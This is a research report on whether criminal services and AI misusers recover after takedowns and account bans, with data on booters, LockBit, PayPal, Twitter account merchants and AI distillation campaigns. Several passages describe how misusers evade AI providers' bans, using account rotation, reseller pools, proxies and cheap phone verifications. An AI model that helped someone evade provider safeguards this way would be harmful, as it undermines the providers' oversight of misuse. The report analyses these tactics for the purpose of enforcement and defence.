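Gray and colleagues report that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54.1% before the takedown to 11.5% afterwards. The two percentages seem to measure different things. They calculate the first by treating 80 as the number of paying victims and 148 as the number of attacks. But LockBit named 1,876 victims in that period, far more than 148 attacks could have produced, and they also give 80 as the number of affiliates who received a payment. The 80 and the 148 are therefore probably both counts of affiliates.

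Comparing affiliates with affiliates is safer. Before the takedown, 80 of 194 affiliates (41%) received at least one payment, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) afterwards. This is still a large decline, though the earlier affiliates had about two years to collect a ransom and the later ones had four months. LockBit's administrator also claimed that the leaked panel was an insignificant part of the business, but the security company Arete saw no incident involving that version of the software in 2025.

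Part of the damage was to LockBit's reputation. Affiliates have to trust the administrator, who alone can supply the tool that unlocks a victim's files and who keeps records that police may seize. TechTarget reported that, after the takedown, Trend Micro saw criminals asking whether LockBit's administrator was cooperating with the authorities, and the operator of another ransomware service warning that they were all at risk. Gray and colleagues think that experienced affiliates left and that LockBit dropped its vetting to attract less skilled replacements. That fits the poor results in the database, but the database cannot show why any particular affiliate stayed away.

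LockBit partly recovered after it released version 5.0 in September 2025. It named 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest group, but this was just under 8% of all victims named on leak sites, well below its old share. Check Point Research, which sells security products, warns that some of the claims may be recycled or invented. The recovery has since weakened. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* counts 15 new claims in the 30 days to 16 November 2026, compared with about 54 a month in the first quarter.

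The total amount of ransomware can stay the same or rise even when one group is damaged, so Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend judging the effect on the group separately from the effect on the total. Check Point Research counted 977 victims on all leak sites in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active groups rose from 51 to a peak of 85 and then fell to 71, as a few large groups took a growing share. One of these large groups, The Gentlemen, belongs to a former affiliate of LockBit and several other services, but they set it up after a dispute over money with a different group, Qilin.

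These totals probably overstate the growth in harm. Check Point Research also reports that the share of victims who pay has fallen to a record low. Since leak sites mainly list victims who refuse, more refusals would lengthen the lists even if attacks didn't increase. But refusals alone are unlikely to explain a doubling, and there is no sign in the figures that LockBit's decline reduced ransomware overall for long.

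### Operation Endgame

In May 2025 police targeted an earlier stage of the ransomware business. Ransomware affiliates often get into a company's network using malware that someone else has already installed there. *Law Enforcement Action Targets Ransomware Operators* (Freed, 2025) describes how Operation Endgame disrupted seven suppliers of such malware, including Qakbot, DanaBot and Trickbot. Police took down 300 servers and 650 domains and issued nearly two dozen arrest warrants, according to ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators*. If many ransomware groups depended on the same few suppliers, removing those suppliers could hurt all of the groups at once.

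Endgame may have reduced ransomware temporarily, but the leak-site counts are too crude to confirm it. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) recorded an average of about 760 victims a month in the first quarter of 2025 and 535 in the third. However, the first quarter was unusually high because a single campaign by the group Cl0p added about 390 victims, and the third-quarter average was higher than a year earlier. By the fourth quarter the average had reached a record of about 805, so any reduction from Endgame had gone by the end of the year.

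### What distinguished the services that stayed closed

Recovery depended partly on whether the people in charge remained free. Hansa's administrators were in custody, and AlphaBay's alleged administrator died in a Thai prison a week after his arrest. Neither market reopened during the weeks that van Wegberg and Verburgh studied. LockBit lost its servers, its decryption keys and many of its accounts, but its administrator was still free and rebuilt the service. Arresting someone less important may achieve little. Police arrested one of Dridex's operators in August 2015, shortly before Dridex expanded. Even the arrest of Silk Road's founder did not stop other people from reusing its name.

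What police seized also seems to matter. In the botnet studies, the effects lasted longer when police took equipment than when they only redirected traffic. In the Hansa and LockBit operations, police also obtained records about customers and publicized this. That gave Hansa's sellers a reason to abandon their online identities and LockBit's affiliates a reason to work for someone else. Both reasons would have been weaker if police had seized only a domain, as they did with many booters.

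The ransomware groups that stopped fit this pattern less well, because the measure most often followed by closure was the seizure of a leak site, which can be replaced. With only 17 groups, and with police often using several measures together, it is impossible to tell which measure led groups to stop.

The table compares these cases with the December 2022 booter seizures. For ransomware services, the customers are the affiliates.

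| Intervention | Service return | Customer return | Harm return | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booters, 2022 | 25 of 48, after a median of 19 hours | About a fifth of visits | About six weeks | Some visitors tried several seized sites |
| Silk Road, 2013 | Other people reused the name within weeks | Not measured | Sales higher within four months | Sellers moved to rival markets |
| 24 darknet market closures, 2011–2019 | Not measured | Not measured | Median of three days, mean of nine | 85% of expected regular users active elsewhere after five days |
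| AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | Neither in the weeks studied | None in the weeks studied | Not measured separately | Dream Market's daily registrations tripled; some sellers apparently changed identity |
| Dridex, 2015 | Never stopped | Not measured | Delivery network grew for over four months | Spread across up to 35 countries |
| Dorkbot, 2015 | Never stopped | Not measured | Downloads hardly changed | Rotated between servers, as it had before |
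| Upatre, after the Dyre arrests of 2015 | Never fully stopped | Not measured | Downloads fell for about six weeks | Moved to new web addresses in April 2016 |
| McColo, 2008 | Not measured | Not measured | Spam fell significantly at first | Not measured |
| 17 ransomware groups, 2020–2024 | Eight continued, two rebranded, seven stopped | Not measured | Usually fewer victims for groups that continued | Moves by individual members not tracked |
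| LockBit, 2024 | Returned, with a larger revival from September 2025 | 75 affiliates in four months, against 194 over about two years | Its own share of victims fell from 20–30% to under 8%; the total for all groups doubled in two years | Rival groups grew; fewer of its own victims in the United States |

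## Why do criminal services recover, and do the same reasons hold for hosted AI?

Criminal services recover because police usually take things that are easy to replace, and because customers can buy from someone else in the meantime. Most causes of recovery also apply to users an AI company has banned. Some apply more strongly, since a banned user has less to rebuild than a booter operator. But an AI company has far more control over its model than police have over a criminal market, and it can close accounts every day.

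*On the Resilience of Illegal Drug Markets* (Bouchard, 2007) attributes that resilience to the markets' decentralised structure and high prices. The markets have no central organisation to destroy, so other dealers easily replace those whom police remove, and high prices give them an incentive to do so. High prices don't explain the resilience of booters well, since Vu and colleagues describe most booters' revenues as trivial. Booters' resilience seems to come more from their low running costs.

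### Cheap parts and spare capacity

A booter's most exposed part is its domain name. After the May 2023 seizures, some operators were back online in about an hour. Operators had also begun to buy domains outside the US. American companies had registered 88% of the domains that police seized in December 2022, but only nine of the 13 (69%) seized in May.

For someone misusing hosted AI, the equivalent of a domain is an account. Many websites require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and a grey market sells these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan. These averages cover more than 500 platforms, mostly social media, shopping and gaming sites, so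 they are only a rough guide to the cost of an AI account. AI providers may also require a payment card or, for some features, a photo ID.

The differences between countries matter more here than the low prices. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. This was largely because platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers. Replacement accounts are cheap at present, but AI companies and governments can make them more expensive, whereas police had no such influence over the price of a domain.

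Spare capacity lets a service continue while its operator replaces a lost part. Some booter operators kept a stock of unused domains, and small booters could switch from one wholesaler of attacks to another. This wholesale trade was concentrated, with ten booters receiving 97% of the automated requests in the logs of the seized domains.

Resellers of AI access keep extra accounts as spare capacity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, its traffic moves to another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

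Smaller operators can do something similar with free software. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API for other programs. It traced 1,588 routes to the underlying models, and about a fifth of these could select or rotate between several accounts. Many users of these projects may only want free AI, so the figure shows how easy rotation has become but is little guide to the amount of crime. A lone fraudster with one account has no spare capacity but can rent some from a reseller.

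### Reaching customers and avoiding arrest

Booters that reopen at a new address have to tell their customers where to find them. Most used Telegram, because Discord, another chat service, quickly banned their channels. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have now almost disappeared from search results. Vu and colleagues suggest that some customers never noticed the new addresses, which may partly explain why the reopened sites attracted so few visitors.

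A banned AI user does not have this problem, because the provider's website is still at the same address and the user has no customers to notify. A reseller's customers connect to the reseller's own website, which the provider cannot close. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines a reseller called Poison Claude, which advertises that it routes each request to one of a pool of accounts without showing the customer which one. If Anthropic bans one of those accounts, the customer may not notice. One of the likely reasons that booters lost visitors therefore does not apply to AI bans.

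Operators who are not arrested can rebuild, as LockBit's administrator did. An AI company cannot arrest anyone, so a ban by itself leaves every offender free to try again. Anthropic attributed three campaigns of illicit distillation to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic could close the accounts and share its evidence with the authorities, but the three companies kept their staff, money and reasons for wanting the data.

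Such campaigns continued after Anthropic published these findings in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This is evidence that the threat of a ban did not deter a newcomer, but it does not show whether the first three companies came back.

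### Demand and rival suppliers

Removing supply leaves demand in place and can draw in new sellers. Bouchard argues that each arrest of a drug dealer creates a vacancy, and each seizure of drugs increases the incentive to produce more. Tough enforcement can therefore increase the number of people who have ever dealt drugs.

Regional blocks on hosted AI may have a similar side effect, by strengthening the resellers that help fraudsters get round account bans. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unauthorised APIs, notes that major AI conferences receive many papers from regions where providers do not sell their best models, such as China. Researchers there have a legitimate use for the models and a reason to buy access through resellers. Their money helps to maintain networks that criminals can use too. Anthropic found one network mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customers'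 requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

Some types of misuse depend on a particular provider more than others. A distiller wants the best available model and would gain less from an older one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a scammer who needs a fluent email can use almost any recent model, or write the email without AI.

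Booter customers could switch to rival suppliers, and AI users also have many alternatives. Hou and colleagues found projects that drew on 64 AI services. But unlike booters, which welcome a rival's former customers, lawful AI companies generally do not want each other's banned users. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices the projects relied on, such as automated access or resale. Anthropic also shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. Such cooperation could make it harder for banned users to switch services, but it cannot stop anyone from running an open-weight model.

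### Does crime always move elsewhere?

Police and researchers faced the same question about burglary and street crime long before booters existed. Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the setting rather than the offender. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes its main methods, which include increasing the effort and risk of a crime and reducing its rewards. The paper treats passwords and other login checks as the online counterpart of fences and gates. Account bans and identity checks likewise increase the effort of misusing a model.

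Evidence from physical places suggests that situational measures against crime push offenders elsewhere less often than critics have traditionally claimed. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 checks for side effects. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and signs of the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion means that crime also falls among targets outside the scheme, for example because burglars overestimate how many streets it covers.

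Reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement to be uncommon.

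The percentages in the 2009 review are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that many of the evaluations were too weak to show whether displacement had occurred, and that most could not compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. Most studies of street crime also look for displacement in neighbouring areas, so they would miss an offender who moved across the city or took up another kind of crime.

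A larger problem is that distance matters much less online. A burglar who avoids one estate has to find another, learn its layout and travel there. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing a burglary. A darknet trader can open another market's website in seconds, and most regular traders moved to another market within five days of a closure. Reviews found signs of displacement in a quarter of checks on physical crime, but that is not a good reason to expect it in only a quarter of AI cases.

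The reasoning behind those reviews still applies. Offenders move when the alternative is worth the effort, so committed ones are more likely to move than casual ones, as happened on the darknet markets. For most AI misusers, moving takes little effort. Someone who types requests into one chatbot can type them into another. Switching takes more work for someone who has built software around a particular model, but many of the projects that Hou and colleagues studied convert different models' answers into a common format, which makes it easier to change supplier.

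### What an AI company can do that police cannot

Because the provider owns the model, a banned AI user loses access to it and keeps only the answers already received. A booter operator who loses a domain, by contrast, still has the software and often the attack servers. Distillers are a partial exception among AI users because they collect answers to train another model, so a ban near the end of a campaign may do little to stop them.

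An AI company can also see requests as users make them, while police usually get a booter's records only if they seize its database. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A typical distillation request might only ask for a careful data analysis, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company uses what it learns from each malicious operation to strengthen its safeguards. It can, for example, change a filter for all users, including those who have returned under new names, whereas police cannot make the surviving booters refuse an attack.

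An AI company can also act faster than police, because it enforces its own terms of service and hears the appeals itself, while police need evidence and legal authority for a seizure. The two booter operations were 142 days apart. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That total includes bans for reasons other than crime, since the grounds listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include opening an account from an unsupported country.

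The provider's main difficulty is finding misuse among a much larger amount of lawful use. Investigators could confirm that a booter was illegal by buying a test attack, and then close it without much concern for its customers. An AI company that bans too readily shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. In the previous six months, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it reviewed appeals more generously. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans, but that could understate the errors, because not everyone who is wrongly banned appeals.

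Finally, a returning booter or ransomware service needs customers to recognise and trust it, while a banned fraudster opening a new AI account wants to avoid being recognised. Damage to reputation, one of the more lasting effects of some police operations, therefore has little effect on AI users. It could matter to resellers, whose customers pay in advance for access that a ban may cut off.

### Two illustrations of speed and cost

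The two simple arithmetic models below illustrate why the frequency of enforcement matters so much, but they leave out most of what happens in a real market.

The first model covers a service or user that police or a provider repeatedly remove and that always comes back. If *T* is the time it is active before each removal and *r* is the time it takes to return, then:

share of time active = *T* / (*T* + *r*)

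If *T* is the 142 days (3,408 hours) between the two operations and *r* is 19 hours, the median time to return after the first, a booter is active for 3,408 of every 3,427 hours, or 99.4% of the time. Police would have to seize it about once a week to reduce that to 90%. The formula does not apply to the 23 booters that never reopened. Because of those closures, a seizure can have a large effect even though the returning sites lose so little time.

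Now suppose an AI company detects a misuser after one hour and the misuser needs another hour to open a new account. The misuser is then active 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, of the time. By detecting misusers this quickly, daily enforcement could make bans much more effective than takedowns.

The advantage disappears if the misuser prepares. With a replacement account ready within a minute, the share rises to 60/61, or 98%. A reseller with many accounts can do better still. If ten accounts are each active half the time and the provider bans them independently, all ten are down together only 1/1,024 of the time, so the reseller has at least one working account 99.9% of the time. If the provider can link the accounts and ban all ten at once, that figure falls to 50%. Against a reseller, linking accounts therefore achieves more than banning individual accounts faster. Anthropic found such links among DeepSeek's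 accounts, which shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

The second model concerns money. If an account costs *c* to obtain and handles *u* requests before a ban, then:

access cost per request = *c* / *u*

This is in addition to anything the user pays for the model's answers. A $10 account that lasts for 5,000 requests adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each request. If the provider bans the account after 50 requests, it adds 20 cents. Reducing *u* by a factor of 100 therefore raises the cost per request as much as increasing the account's price to $1,000 would.

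The distillation campaigns give some idea of *u* in practice. The three that Anthropic described in February 2026 made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Freifeld's reported figures for Alibaba imply about 1,150. If each account cost $10, this would have added about 1.5 cents per exchange in the first case and 0.9 cents in the second. Some accounts may still have been active when the count ended, and any further exchanges they made would lower these costs.

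A new account can also be worth more than it costs. Poison Claude says it uses accounts that come with bonus credit, such as $100 to spend on Amazon's cloud service, and charges customers 5–15% of the official price. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5–15, so the business profits from these sales only if each account costs it less than that. An early ban would hurt the business, and so would ending the bonus for new customers.

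Whether a higher cost stops someone depends on what the requests are worth to them. A hypothetical scammer who expects to earn one cent from each AI-written message would carry on if each request cost 0.2 cents and stop if it cost 20 cents. A hypothetical extortionist who needs 2,000 requests to break into a company would pay $4 at the lower price and $400 at the higher one, which is still very little compared with a $50,000 ransom. Frequent bans could therefore end a lot of low-value abuse but have almost no effect on the most profitable crimes.

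### Five predictions that could prove false

If misuse of hosted AI responds to bans as booters responded to seizures, five things should happen. The thresholds below are round numbers based on the booter results. The predictions are about bans and cancelled keys, not filters.

1. Organised misusers will return quickly. More than half of the operations that a provider bans should have working access again within a week. Just over half of the booters reopened after December 2022, and an AI account is easier to replace than a website with customers. The prediction is false if most of these operations are still shut out a month later.

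2. Bans will drive away casual users more than committed ones. The number of people misusing a model should fall by a larger percentage than the amount of misuse, as the cost model implies. If those who leave had been just as active as those who stay, the prediction is false.

3. Total misuse, counted across all suppliers, will fall only briefly. After an unusually large wave of bans it should return to its earlier level within about six weeks. A clear reduction that lasted three months without another such wave would count against this. Providers ban accounts every day, so there may be few distinct waves to study, and constant pressure could keep misuse at a lower level without producing a visible dip and recovery.

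4. Repeated action will have weaker effects. A second wave of similar size and method should reduce misuse by a smaller percentage than the first, because the least committed users have already left and the rest have prepared. The booter evidence for this is weak, because the second operation was much smaller. There is also a good reason to expect the opposite for AI, where the provider can learn from each wave. If later waves work as well as the first or better, the prediction is false.

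5. Misusers who cannot return will move to other suppliers. Use of rival models, resellers or open-weight models for the same purposes should rise as misuse at the first provider falls. To test this, several providers would have to compare their records, and even then they would miss people running a model on their own computers. The prediction is false if misuse elsewhere stays level, and the case against it would be stronger still if misuse elsewhere also fell, as crime often did in the streets around a police operation.

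## What happens when a legitimate company shuts out abusive customers?

An AI company that bans abusers is removing them from a lawful service it owns, as payment companies, social networks and web infrastructure firms did long before. Researchers have measured the results in three cases. After PayPal closed booters' accounts, one large booter's income fell by about half within a year. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts had working accounts to sell again two weeks after a mass suspension. A harassment forum that several suppliers had dropped came back with about half its former activity.

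### PayPal and the booters

In 2014 most booters took payment mainly through PayPal, which does not allow merchants to sell abusive services. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, tested the effect of enforcing that rule. For about six weeks from 22 April 2014, their software visited 60 booters' websites and recorded the PayPal accounts the booters used. The researchers began reporting to PayPal the accounts of 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time. PayPal investigated the accounts, froze them along with any money inside, and searched for other booters itself.

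Within a day or two, the share of the 23 booters that were online and able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about 50%. It later fell to around 10%, then varied between 10% and 30%. The average PayPal account lasted about eight days before the crackdown and just over three during it. Seven of the booters closed, and some operators blamed money lost in frozen accounts. Karami and colleagues had no comparison group, and small booters often close anyway, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures, but the sudden loss of PayPal payments is much harder to explain without the crackdown.

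Some booters tried to keep using PayPal by replacing accounts faster, much as resellers of AI access do. One went through 22 accounts, which lasted less than two days each on average. Others sent customers through an intermediate web page so that PayPal could not see which site they came from. A few made customers open a support ticket to get the payment details, which defeated automated monitoring but put off people who wanted to buy immediately.

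The best evidence on income comes from vDOS, the booter that also sold attacks wholesale. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017) analysed a leaked copy of its database covering two years, $597,000 in revenue and 915,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, reported their main findings. In the five months before August 2015, vDOS received an average of $28,523 a month through PayPal. In August, when account closures began to affect it, PayPal income fell by $12,458 (44%). Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360 (71%), replacing about half of the loss.

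vDOS then tried other companies that process card payments. These brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 the following June, probably because each company closed the account once it learned what vDOS was selling. By July 2016 vDOS accepted only Bitcoin. Its monthly income had fallen from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000, and its attacks from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although the attack records are incomplete.

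Many customers apparently left rather than learn to use Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that vDOS customers who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch. Karami and colleagues saw a similar pattern across booters. At two booters that accepted PayPal, 15% and 23% of the people who registered bought a subscription, compared with less than 2% at Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin. Lizard Stresser had also been in the news, so many of the people who registered there may have been merely curious.

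vDOS's decline lasted about a year, far longer than the six-week fall in attacks after the 2022 police seizures. But vDOS was only one booter, and the customers who left may have bought attacks elsewhere. The drop in revenue may also overstate the operators' losses, because PayPal had frozen some of the money they were nominally earning. vDOS still took most of its income through PayPal a year after the first closures, so PayPal had to keep looking for new accounts.

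This result is old, and paying in Bitcoin, which was unfamiliar to many customers in 2015, is probably less of an obstacle today. The FBI seized 48 large booters in 2022, so the loss of PayPal did not end the trade.

### Twitter's mass suspension

A banned user needs a new account, and specialised merchants sell accounts in bulk. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 of these merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. To get past Twitter's checks, the merchants registered accounts through thousands of hijacked computers, and they paid services to solve the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. They often stored accounts for months before selling them, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend an older account.

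Accounts that the researchers bought from the same merchant tended to have similarly constructed names and to skip the same steps after registration. One merchant's software completed the sign-up form in a second or less. The researchers used these patterns to build an automatic detector and ran it on all accounts registered since March 2012. Twitter suspended the several million accounts that the detector flagged. The researchers estimate that this disabled 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered.

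Few honest users seem to have lost their accounts. Twitter received reinstatement requests for only 0.08% of the suspended accounts, and found that 93% of those requests were fraudulent. By comparison, appeals to Anthropic in the first half of 2026 equalled about 3.5% of its bans. Twitter's figure is low partly because many of the accounts had not yet been sold, so nobody was using them.

Immediately after the suspension, the researchers ordered accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that arrived. One merchant complained that every seller had lost their stock, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts. Twitter had suspended only 54% of these, because the merchants had registered new accounts.

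Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices, but far fewer of the accounts worked. At four cents an account, with one in ten working, each working account cost 40 cents. Two weeks later it cost about nine cents. These figures assume no refunds or replacements, though some merchants promised replacements for 48 hours. Even at the worst point, a spammer could have bought a working account for less than a dollar, probably within a few days.

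The study ended too soon to show whether the merchants recovered completely, and it did not measure whether spam fell. These merchants typically registered only 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require Twitter to make registration more expensive and to detect fraudulent accounts at sign-up.

The trade in social media accounts has survived. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, including 3,319 on X (formerly Twitter). The paper's abstract gives a median asking price of $157, while its conclusion gives $120. Both figures are thousands of times the 2013 price, but the increase does not show that registration has become thousands of times harder, because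 many of the newer accounts come with followers and a history of posts, whereas the earlier merchants mostly sold accounts in bulk with little or no history.

### A forum that lost its suppliers

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, often against transgender or disabled people. In August 2022 a member sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist by falsely reporting that she had committed murder. She then campaigned publicly for technology companies to stop serving the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies the results using 10.1 million forum posts, messages from the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic.

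Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, dropped it on 3 September. The forum moved to a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, which dropped it two days later. It then moved to DiamWall, which did the same on 15 September. The forum was offline for about a week from 19 September. It went down for another week in late October, when several large networks that carry internet traffic blocked it, and then returned. The owner had moved it to different hosts, eventually including a company he had founded, and had built his own protection against attacks.

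At the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits were all at about half their previous levels. Many members had used Telegram while the forum was down, and on some days in October and November the forum and Telegram together had more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most of the Telegram activity returned to the forum once it was stable. Posts on the forum's main rival did not increase significantly.

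Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, while about half of the core members stayed. The core members were the most active 9% and had written about 80% of the posts. These percentages are misleading evidence for the prediction that bans drive away casual users first, because they cover all 57,589 people who had posted since 2013. Many of them had probably stopped posting years before Cloudflare acted, and casual users were more likely to have stopped. The halving of daily activity is a better measure of what the companies achieved.

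In 2023 Kiwi Farms had further outages and spent several months mainly on the dark web. Vu and colleagues report that activity at one point matched its level "before the interruption", though they may mean one of the later outages and not the 2022 campaign. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, describes how the forum's owner bought his own servers and developed his defences further. When Cloudflare had a global outage on 18 November 2025, people struggled to reach X and ChatGPT, but Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen thinks most sites would lack the ability or determination to do what the owner did.

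The companies also stopped trying to keep the forum offline. The campaign lost most of its supporters within weeks, and by January 2023 the forum's owner claimed that none of the largest networks still blocked it. An AI company has more reason to keep enforcing a ban because the misuse happens on its own service.

### What the price of a fake account shows

When several merchants compete to sell accounts, the price should be close to what it costs them to get past a platform's checks, plus a profit. So a check that hardly changes the price probably does little to stop people willing to buy an account.

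Thomas and colleagues found Facebook accounts on sale for about 10 cents without phone verification and $0.45–1.50 with it, so the phone check added roughly $0.35–1.40. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) reports that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. People paid to solve sign-up puzzles charged 70 cents per thousand, so a puzzle added less than a tenth of a cent. But merchants also found ways to make phone checks cheaper. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes the purchase of 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and reports that sellers widely used free internet phone services to pass the check.

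The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, the source of the national prices given earlier, now tracks this market daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which introduced the index, covers 197 countries. The University of Cambridge gives worldwide average prices of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. These prices are for text-message checks alone, so they are not directly comparable with the 2013 prices of finished accounts.

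Fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts cost more partly because other users can see which country a phone number comes from. Someone trying to influence voters in one country needs a local number, while a fake Facebook account can come from almost anywhere. Prices also rose before national elections, by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because demand increased. A high price can therefore reflect either a strong barrier or unusually eager buyers. A low price with plenty of stock is easier to interpret, because it means sellers can pass the check cheaply and often.

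OpenAI's phone check looks like a weak barrier by this measure. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that new ChatGPT accounts no longer need one, and that API users need one only for their first key. According to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, one number works for up to three checks. At the index's American average, the check would add about $0.26 to the cost of an API account, or about $0.09 if the buyer could use the number three times. The price of a verification for OpenAI could differ from that average, but a phone check at this price would stop few people who expect to make money from the account.

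Sellers also advertise accounts that have passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*, a survey by a security company, lists a Chinese-language shop offering TikTok accounts whose owners have supposedly passed China's real-name verification. Another seller offers trusted Google advertising accounts for £5–300. These adverts may be false, and eight of the 27 Twitter merchants tried to sell Thomas and colleagues the same accounts more than once.

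Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers, but usually only in their own country. After Russia banned registrations by third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Such a ban makes little difference to a platform that accepts foreign numbers.

An AI company could learn more by buying accounts itself, as the Twitter researchers did, and measuring how many work, how long they last and how much misuse each one allows before a ban. A rise in the cost per request would be better evidence that enforcement is working than a rise in bans.

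### Is this a better precedent than police seizures?

The three cases differ in how closely they resemble an AI company banning its users.

| Case | Who lost access | What they could use instead | What the company could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Booter operators | New PayPal accounts, other processors or Bitcoin | Payments, but not the attacks |
| Twitter | Account merchants and their customers | New Twitter accounts | Sign-ups, posts and connections between users |
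| Kiwi Farms | The forum's owner and, indirectly, its members | Other suppliers, then the owner's own servers | Web traffic and public posts |

Twitter is the closest match to a hosted AI provider. It could watch abuse on its own service, suspend millions of accounts at once and change its sign-up checks. PayPal could not see the attacks and relied partly on outside researchers to find the booters' accounts. Its case is most relevant to AI resellers, who, like booters, need a convenient way for customers to pay. Kiwi Farms is a weaker match because its owner, unlike a banned AI user, kept the software needed to start again elsewhere.

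These cases are clearly a better guide than police seizures to what happens after an account ban, because they involve companies enforcing their own rules against people who can return under a new name. The Twitter study also measured the supply of replacement accounts, which any provider that bans users has to deal with. It suggests that a very large and accurate wave of bans can make most of the available accounts useless, but merchants can replace a good part of them within two weeks unless the company also improves its sign-up checks.

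But Twitter and PayPal were harder to replace than most AI models. A spammer who wants to reach Twitter's users has to be on Twitter, and booters wanted PayPal because their customers already used it. Fewer banned AI users may therefore return to the same provider than these cases suggest, and more may go to a different one.

The evidence is also weaker than for the booter seizures. None of the three studies had a comparison group or measured total harm across every service the abusers could have moved to. The Twitter study is the better basis for predicting how quickly banned users can get new accounts, but the booter seizures are still the better basis for predicting total misuse.

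## What do AI misusers do after their accounts are banned?

The few AI misusers known to have returned after a ban seem to have recovered faster than sellers of fake Twitter accounts, who needed about two weeks to rebuild part of their stock. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of fraudulent accounts, and the operator of a covert research platform returned within days. But AI companies choose which cases to publish and rarely say what happened after a ban, so there is no reliable figure for the share of banned misusers who return.

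### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

The most detailed case is in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Alibaba's operators collected answers from two of Anthropic's Opus models to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Each of their requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. To hide their identities, they used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections.

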